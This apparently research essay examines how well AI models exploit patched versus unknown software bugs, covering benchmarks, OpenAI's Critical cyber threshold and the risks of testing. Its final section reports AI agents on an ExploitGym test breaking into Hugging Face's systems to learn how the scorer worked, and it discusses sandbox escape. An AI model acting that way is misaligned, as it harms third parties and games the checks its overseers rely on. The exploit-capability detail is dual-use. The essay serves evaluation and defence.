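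Even in a fair test, a model that fails on every bug could still exploit others, because test sets are small and an attacker needs only one bug. In ExploitBench's main condition, none of the eight public models reached code execution on any of the 41 bugs, but a model's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. At that rate, a model given 50 similar bugs would exploit three or four of them on average.

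### If a model succeeds on patched bugs

The argument from success to danger needs different premises:

1. The model exploits a substantial share of the patched bugs.
2. It does so with skills it would still have without the patch, and not by remembering a published exploit.
3. Unknown bugs are about as exploitable as the ones in the test.
4. The model can find usable bugs, and recognise them, at a cost an attacker would accept.

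Skill on n-days carries over to zero-days fairly well at the exploitation stage. Once an agent has a reliable crash, the patch is of little further use, because patches rarely show how to build a primitive or get past a mitigation. Anthropic's Windows results, on bugs patched after the models' training cutoffs, show that Mythos Preview can build an exploit without having memorized one.

The argument depends mainly on whether finding bugs is the bottleneck, and for some models it has been. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did well on ExploitBench but built no full exploit chain when it had to find its own bugs. Finding bugs and exploiting them can also improve separately, as they did in Anthropic's Opus 5.

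However, the attacker doesn't need the model to find bugs. A skilled person can find one and give it to the model, and automated testing tools already produce many crashes. A high score on patched bugs would be a good guide to how much the model helps an attacker who has a supply of crashes from unfixed bugs, but at best an upper limit on how much it helps an attacker who has only the model.

### What hints are worth

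Researchers can measure how much a patch helps by giving agents the same bugs with more or less information. The best-known experiment of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested ten language models on 15 published bugs, mostly in web software. With the public description of each bug, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 per cent). The other nine models exploited none even with the descriptions, so only GPT-4 was tested without them.

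Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting bugs than at finding them, but their figures suggest that finding bugs was not the only difficulty. If it had been, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of the five bugs it correctly identified without the descriptions, out of 15 cases. It exploited only one.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from counting the best of five attempts. An agent that identifies the bug in only one of its five attempts has one chance to exploit it. GPT-4 succeeded in 40 per cent of single attempts when given the description, so one chance at each of five bugs would produce about two exploits, which is not far from the one success observed.

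They also misreport the result for newer bugs, writing that GPT-4 found 55.6 per cent of those published after its knowledge cutoff. That is 5 out of 9, but they count 11 such bugs, so the figure is probably the share of the nine that GPT-4 had exploited when given a description. If so, all five bugs it identified were too recent to have been in its main training data.

The more serious problem is that the agent could search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the bugs. Most were a few lines long, and all were linked from the bugs' entries in the US government's vulnerability database. He argued that GPT-4 had probably retrieved these exploits instead of writing its own. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one bug and no web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public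 exploits include.

Rohlf could not prove his explanation, because Fang and colleagues did not release their prompts, code or transcripts. But if he is right, the drop from 87 to 7 per cent mostly measures the value of knowing what to search for. It doesn't show how much harder zero-days are than n-days, so evaluators shouldn't use it to predict performance on unknown bugs from a score on patched ones.

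CyberGym offers a larger and cleaner comparison. Wang, Shi and colleagues posed the same 1,507 bugs with four levels of information, each adding to the one before. The grader compares the vulnerable and fixed versions, as usual. The scores are for GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, an open-source agent program, with at most 100 steps per bug.

| Level | What the agent receives | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|
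| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a description of the bug (median length 24 words) | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a report of which functions were running when the reference PoC crashed the program | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the source code of the fixed version | 17.1% |

A description of a couple of dozen words nearly tripled the agent's score. Adding the patch and the fixed code raised it by only four more percentage points, but the agent already had the description and the location of the crash. The patch might have helped much more without those other hints.

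Even with every hint, GPT-4.1 failed to trigger 83 per cent of the bugs it was shown, so finding them was not its main obstacle. As models get better at triggering bugs, finding them should account for more of the remaining difficulty.

Results at the lowest level probably understate how well the agent could find bugs, because it got no credit for triggering a bug other than the intended one. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the successes at that level, since GPT-4.1 triggered 5 of the 142 bugs published after its training cutoff, which is also 3.5 per cent.

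CyberGym measures success only up to a crash. Hints still matter after that point, since agents in KEX-bench built kernel primitives at roughly three times the rate when given a PoC. ExploitGym could extend the comparison to full exploits, because evaluators can include or withhold the description, the PoC and the patch separately.

Results depend on how evaluators organise the agents as well as on what they tell them. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a follow-up involving several members of Fang's group, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues report that single agents did poorly when they weren't told about the bug, because they struggled to explore many possibilities and to plan far ahead. Teams of agents could exploit some of the same kind of bugs. Zhu and colleagues call a bug a zero-day if the agent doesn't know about it in advance. That includes published bugs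 whose descriptions evaluators hold back, so exploiting one of these is weaker evidence than finding a bug that its maintainers have missed.

### Bugs that agents found for themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues also had agents look for unknown bugs, which allows a direct check of whether scores on known bugs predict success on unknown ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without hints. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found. GPT-4.1 had scored 9.4 per cent on known bugs with a description, and GPT-5 had scored 22.0 per cent on the smaller sample.

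The CyberGym paper concludes that its benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. The two models compared did rank in the same order on known and unknown bugs, but two models are too few to establish much. Both tests also required a crash in the same kind of software. The result supports using a model's success at triggering known bugs to predict its success at triggering unknown ones, but it doesn't show that a model that can exploit known bugs will find its own.

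Newer models have done more than crash programs. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model can find zero-days in both open-source and closed-source software and develop working PoC exploits for them with little human steering. For this reason, Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners. In Kim and colleagues' search of the Windows kernel, the strongest models each found dozens of bugs without a patch or advisory, which is independent evidence that recent models can find bugs in hard targets.

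Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives a broader picture of GPT-6 Astra. It uses real software and hardware with no planted bugs, and an agent may have to find a new bug or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, called Elite. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench at the time, so it did much better on patched bugs than on targets where nobody had pointed to a bug.

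OpenAI's largest set of zero-day results comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a security model released to vetted customers in November 2026. According to *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, an automated system built around the model searched the Linux kernel and identified 2,308 possible bugs. It reproduced 1,724 of them and built working exploits for 948, each of which gives an ordinary user administrator rights. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown.

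The system reproduced 75 per cent of its candidates and exploited 55 per cent of those it reproduced. On ExploitGym, where agents start from someone else's PoC, the same model solved 48.5 per cent of the tasks. The 55 and 48.5 per cent rates are close, as one would expect if skill at exploiting patched bugs carries over to bugs the model finds itself.

The match is only suggestive, because ExploitGym mixes kernel bugs with bugs in browsers and ordinary programs, and the Linux system may have had far more time per bug. A firmer test would compare the exploit rates for known and unknown bugs within the same search. The Linux figures are also OpenAI's own. OpenAI reports finding 81 unknown high-severity bugs in a parallel search of Firefox, and Mozilla has provided some outside confirmation by crediting OpenAI's researchers with several of the bugs listed in its security notice for Firefox 159.

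Some recent evidence falls between n-days and zero-days. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, September 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer who had heard about a security problem before its fix was public. He said his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". The agents had no patch to read, but the bug was not a zero-day because the people responsible for the software already knew about it.

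A rumour of this kind reveals that a bug exists and roughly what it concerns, which puts it between CyberGym's two lowest levels. If so little information is often enough to build an exploit, the detail in a patch matters less to current models than it did to GPT-4.1, and tests on patched bugs have become a better guide to what a model can do without a patch. But this is one person's account, with no record of failed attempts, and an experienced maintainer may direct an agent better than most attackers would. Open-source projects usually keep a bug secret until the fix is ready. The same post quotes the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the maintainer's argument, that this practice can't survive if a hint turns into an exploit so quickly.

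### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The difference between patched and unknown bugs has practical consequences, because OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models refer to zero-days. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

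- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had rated no earlier model above High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, quoting the two conditions almost word for word from the 2025 framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

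Tests on patched bugs bear on some parts of the definition and not on others.

| Part of the Critical definition | What tests on patched bugs can show |
|---|---|
| Functional exploits | Direct evidence, for the steps from a known bug to control |
| Zero-days | Nothing about finding or judging bugs, unless an agent abandons its assigned bug for an unknown one |
| All severity levels | Little, because evaluators often pick bugs of one type or severity |
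| Many hardened critical systems | Evidence on separate components, such as a script engine or a kernel, often with some defences off |
| Without human intervention | Good evidence for the exploiting stage, where agents work alone |
| Novel attacks from a high-level goal | Nothing, because the task names the bug and the required result |

OpenAI therefore bases its case for the Critical rating on more than ExploitBench. Its test on newer V8 bugs produced some zero-day evidence by accident, when Astra used the two previously unknown bugs. The main support comes from the expert-led assessments on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

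That evidence fits the zero-day part of the definition well and other parts less well. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The threshold requires no human intervention, but OpenAI describes the assessments as expert-led, so it is unclear how much the experts guided the model. Irregular's results also show that Astra still failed against most medium and hard targets, though the definition doesn't require success against most targets. But a company that waited for proof on every part of the definition would decide too late to protect the model during development.

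Tests on patched bugs are more relevant to the High threshold. If a shortage of expertise in building exploits is the main limit on attackers, as Xiao and colleagues argue, a model that supplies that expertise removes a bottleneck even if it can't find new bugs.

These tests are most useful as an early warning for the Critical threshold. The framework calls for evaluations cheap enough for OpenAI to repeat on every new model, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A set of patched bugs works well as a repeated evaluation, and a sharp rise in the score is a reason to begin an expert search for zero-days. A low score is not enough reason to skip that search, because the model may have run out of turns, used an unsuitable agent program or faced harder bugs than it would have picked.

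## Is it safer to test with patched bugs?

An expert search for zero-days can show more about a model than a set of patched bugs, but each success leaves the evaluators with a secret vulnerability that could do harm if it leaked. Tests on patched bugs mostly avoid this problem, but they still carry risks. An exploit for a patched bug works on any machine without the update, and an agent that can build exploits may attack something other than its assigned target.

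### What evaluators avoid

When an agent finds a zero-day, the evaluators have to store the details securely, report the bug to the software's maintainers and keep it secret until a fix is ready. If someone steals the details before then, users have no update to install. WannaCry used a leaked exploit for a bug that had been kept secret.

Searching for new bugs also creates work for people. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' search of the Windows kernel each found dozens of bugs, and people have to check, report and fix every one. A test on patched bugs creates none of this work as long as the agents keep to their assigned bugs.

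A leaked exploit does less harm when a fix exists, because defenders can install the update instead of waiting for a vendor to write one. Attackers also have the same public patch to start from as the agents, so a leak saves them work that they could in principle have done themselves.

Evaluators can also do things to an offline copy that would be reckless on a live system. Anthropic's consistency test on Firefox involved 2,700 attempts to crash the program. On an isolated machine, evaluators only have to restart after a crash, and nobody else is affected.

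Other laboratories can repeat a test built on patched bugs because the targets stay the same. OpenAI ran its own models on ExploitBench within four months of the benchmark's publication, and nobody had to share an unknown bug for it to do so. A zero-day search is harder to repeat because maintainers fix whatever the first search finds. Repetition by outsiders matters for safety because without it the public has only a developer's word for how dangerous its model is.

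### Machines without the update

Wang and colleagues included only bugs with fixes in the original project's code, and they conclude that the ExploitGym data poses no immediate risk to the software ecosystem. That conclusion is too strong, because a fix in the original project can take months to reach users, as sometimes happens on Linux.

Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates by itself and installs them on restart, and Mozilla can ship an urgent fix outside its normal schedule. But Xiao and colleagues found a median gap of 19 days between fix and release. During that gap, anyone could read the fix but ordinary users could not install it, so they were about as exposed as they would be to a zero-day. Mozilla has recently moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should shorten the gap.

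On Windows, the fix and the update arrive together, but machines take time to install the update. Windows Autopatch typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of machines and forces a restart only on day 11, while Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits within hours.

Many organisations take far longer than that. SecurityWeek reports that, in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time to patch a bug fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations patched only 26 per cent of the bugs on a US government list of flaws that attackers have already used, down from 38 per cent. The median probably covers only the bugs that organisations finished patching, since they left most of the list unpatched. If so, the typical bug stays open for longer than 43 days.

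The median organisation also had 16 listed bugs to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Multiplying these counts by the unpatched shares gives a rough estimate of the backlog, which grew from about 7 bugs per organisation (62 per cent of 11) to about 12 (74 per cent of 16).

Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances are even harder to update, because they often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. Xiao and colleagues note that n-days have historically done most of their harm on systems like these. Desktop software can also fall behind on patches. For example, the chat application that Hacktron attacked contained an outdated copy of Chrome.

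### How quickly attackers move

Mandiant's average time from patch to first attack fell to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Zero-days, which are attacked before a patch exists, pull these averages down, so the averages are weak evidence about patched bugs.

The three bugs that Mandiant's investigators saw attackers use most in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and all began as zero-days. Attackers kept exploiting at least two of them after the patches. At least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches, and three more did so afterwards. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups also exploited the SAP flaw after its patch.

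The later groups may have copied an existing exploit instead of building their own from the patch. If an exploit leaked from an evaluator's test, others could copy it in the same way.

Using its own data, the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe bugs that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The increase shows that attackers are exploiting more new bugs, but the count may include some zero-days, so it doesn't show how many of the exploits came from patches.

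It is unclear how much AI has contributed. Verizon claims, in an announcement quoted by IT Brew, that attackers' use of AI is shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours". But Mandiant's consultants do not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and they trace the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Both accounts describe 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so neither shows what attackers could do with a model that strong.

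### What a leaked exploit adds

The harm from a leaked exploit depends on what attackers could already build. If a bug is old and has a published exploit, a second exploit gives attackers almost nothing new. If the bug is recent, the harm depends on who can use the model.

Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model fees, so an attacker with access to the model would gain little by stealing one. But Anthropic had restricted access, and none of the public models in the same test built a Windows exploit, so the eight exploits were worth much more to everyone else. Evaluators most need to know when a restricted model can build exploits that public models can't, and those are also the exploits they most need to protect.

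### Bugs that Microsoft considered hard to exploit

Choosing bugs that look hard to exploit may not make testing much safer. Microsoft publishes ratings of how likely bugs in its software are to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 bugs in Anthropic's test that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited.

This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because Microsoft is predicting exploits, not crashes. The model's eight full exploits are better evidence. Xiao and colleagues give Microsoft's rating for only one of them, but their counts let us work out the minimum number that were for lower-rated bugs. The model triggered only 5 of the 7 bugs that Microsoft considered more dangerous. If it exploited only bugs that it could also trigger, at most 5 of the exploits were for those bugs, so at least 3 were for the 14 bugs with lower ratings.

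Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do, and that it may have to change them as models like Mythos Preview become widely available. Nobody gave human experts the same 21 bugs, so this explanation is untested. Even so, organisations that postpone updates for lower-rated bugs are taking a risk, since a model may already be able to exploit some of them. The result also means that evaluators can't treat a low rating as a sign that a leaked exploit would be harmless.

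### What each precaution protects and costs

Evaluators have taken different precautions, and each gives up something in return.

| Precaution | Used by | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only fixes that have been public for 90 days | Xiao and colleagues, for Firefox | Users who update within about two months of a release | Fewer bugs that postdate a model's knowledge cutoff |
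| Stop at a primitive | Jang and colleagues | Systems that a finished exploit could attack | No evidence on whether a model can take full control |
| Publish the test but not the strongest model's transcripts | Lee and Brumley | Outsiders' ability to repeat the test; secrecy of the most advanced exploits | Developers can train on the tasks; outsiders can't check the most important result |
| Turn safeguards off only for approved researchers | Wang and colleagues | The public, from models without filters | Outsiders need a company's permission to repeat the test in full |

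Anthropic's 90-day waiting period usually gives users less than 90 days to update, because Xiao and colleagues count from the day a fix appeared in Mozilla's public code, and the release typically followed 19 days later. When they published their results on 8 June 2026, Firefox 149, which fixed three of the bugs, had been out for 76 days, which is still plenty of time for a browser that updates itself. They state no waiting period for Windows, but they published 118 days after Microsoft's February patches.

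Waiting until a patch is three months old doesn't delay tests of a new model, because evaluators can use patches that have already reached that age. The main drawback is a greater risk of contamination. The wait also does little to protect industrial controllers and medical devices that their owners seldom update.

KEX-bench stops at the exploit primitive, before the model gains full privileges. This protects Linux users better than Windows users, because attackers have well-established ways to get from the primitive in the Windows tasks to full privileges. That last step is less routine for models, and Opus 4.8 failed at it in Anthropic's test. Stopping at the primitive therefore withholds something useful from weaker attackers, but evaluators can't learn from the benchmark which models can gain full privileges.

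Lee and Brumley published their code, the containers that hold each vulnerable version of V8, and the public models' transcripts. The transcripts probably help attackers very little, because the bugs are public and people have already written about them. The containers are a greater concern because each one comes with its grader, so any developer, including one with weak safeguards, can use it to train a model to build exploits. Defenders can use the same containers, and nobody has measured which side the release helps more.

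Withholding Mythos Preview's transcripts keeps its V8 exploits out of circulation, but outsiders have to take the paper's most striking result on trust.

Wang and colleagues ran models under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lift the usual filters for approved security research. This shows what an attacker could do after getting round the filters. A researcher without approval could mistake a working filter for a weak model, since OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress on ExploitGym.

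Wang and colleagues write that they conducted all their experiments under the two programmes, but this can't apply to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Restricted access works only where a company controls who uses its model. An open-weight model is published for download, so attackers can run it on their own machines and remove any safeguards.

The programmes also don't remove any reluctance a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The refusals probably had little effect on the scores. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 862 tasks it didn't refuse, or about 6 per cent, and at that rate it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused.

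### Other bugs along the way

A test on patched bugs can still reveal unknown ones. ExploitGym's agents often switched from their assigned bug to another, which they sometimes found by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by generating large numbers of test inputs. ExploitGym uses old versions of software, so many of these other bugs may already be fixed in newer versions. But some tests, including CyberGym and OpenAI's test on newer V8 bugs, have certainly revealed zero-days.

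Evaluators can look for zero-days by running every unexpected exploit on the current release of the software. If an exploit still works, the bug has no released fix. Failure is less conclusive, because small changes between versions can break an exploit without removing the bug. It is therefore better to also extract and run an input that triggers the bug without exploiting it.

Wang and colleagues promise to withhold the details of any unknown bug until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. Such deadlines are standard in security research, partly because they put pressure on slow vendors. But if a vendor misses the deadline, even a test built on patched bugs can end up publicising an unpatched one, which may leave users exposed. Wang and colleagues don't report whether any unknown bugs came up. Lee and Brumley write that, to the best of their ability, they confirmed that the models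 produced no new zero-days, but don't describe how they checked.

An exploit for a patched bug may also contain a new technique that the patch doesn't stop, such as a way past a mitigation that may work again with other bugs. Wang and colleagues apply their 90-day rule to new exploitation techniques too, although strengthening a mitigation can take a vendor longer than fixing a single bug. In their runs, agents escaped V8's heap sandbox using methods that were already public. Mythos Preview's unusually reliable V8 exploit used a previously unpublished approach, though it may be useful only for that bug.

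### Agents that act outside the task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

Every bug in ExploitGym already had a fix, but that did not protect Hugging Face. Tests on patched bugs therefore need to be contained as strongly as searches for zero-days, because in both cases evaluators give a capable agent a goal and the tools to attack software.

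In published tests, Xiao et al. and Jang et al. cut their agents off from outside networks, while Wang et al. allowed connections to a short list of approved sites. Full isolation is safer, but evaluators must install in advance everything the agent might need, and the agent can't look up documentation as a real attacker would.

Checking transcripts after a run is enough to keep a score valid, but not to prevent harm to third parties. Lee and Brumley's audit program, for example, examines each run only after it ends, so it alone could not have stopped an attack in progress.

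The risk of an escape also grows with the number of runs. Lee and Brumley's full study had 2,337. If an agent escaped its test environment in one run in a thousand, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape in a study of that size would be 1 − 0.999²³³⁷, or about 90 per cent. In a pilot of 50 runs, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. Evaluators therefore can't infer from a pilot with no escapes that the full study will be safe, and they need to be able to halt runs while the agents are still working.
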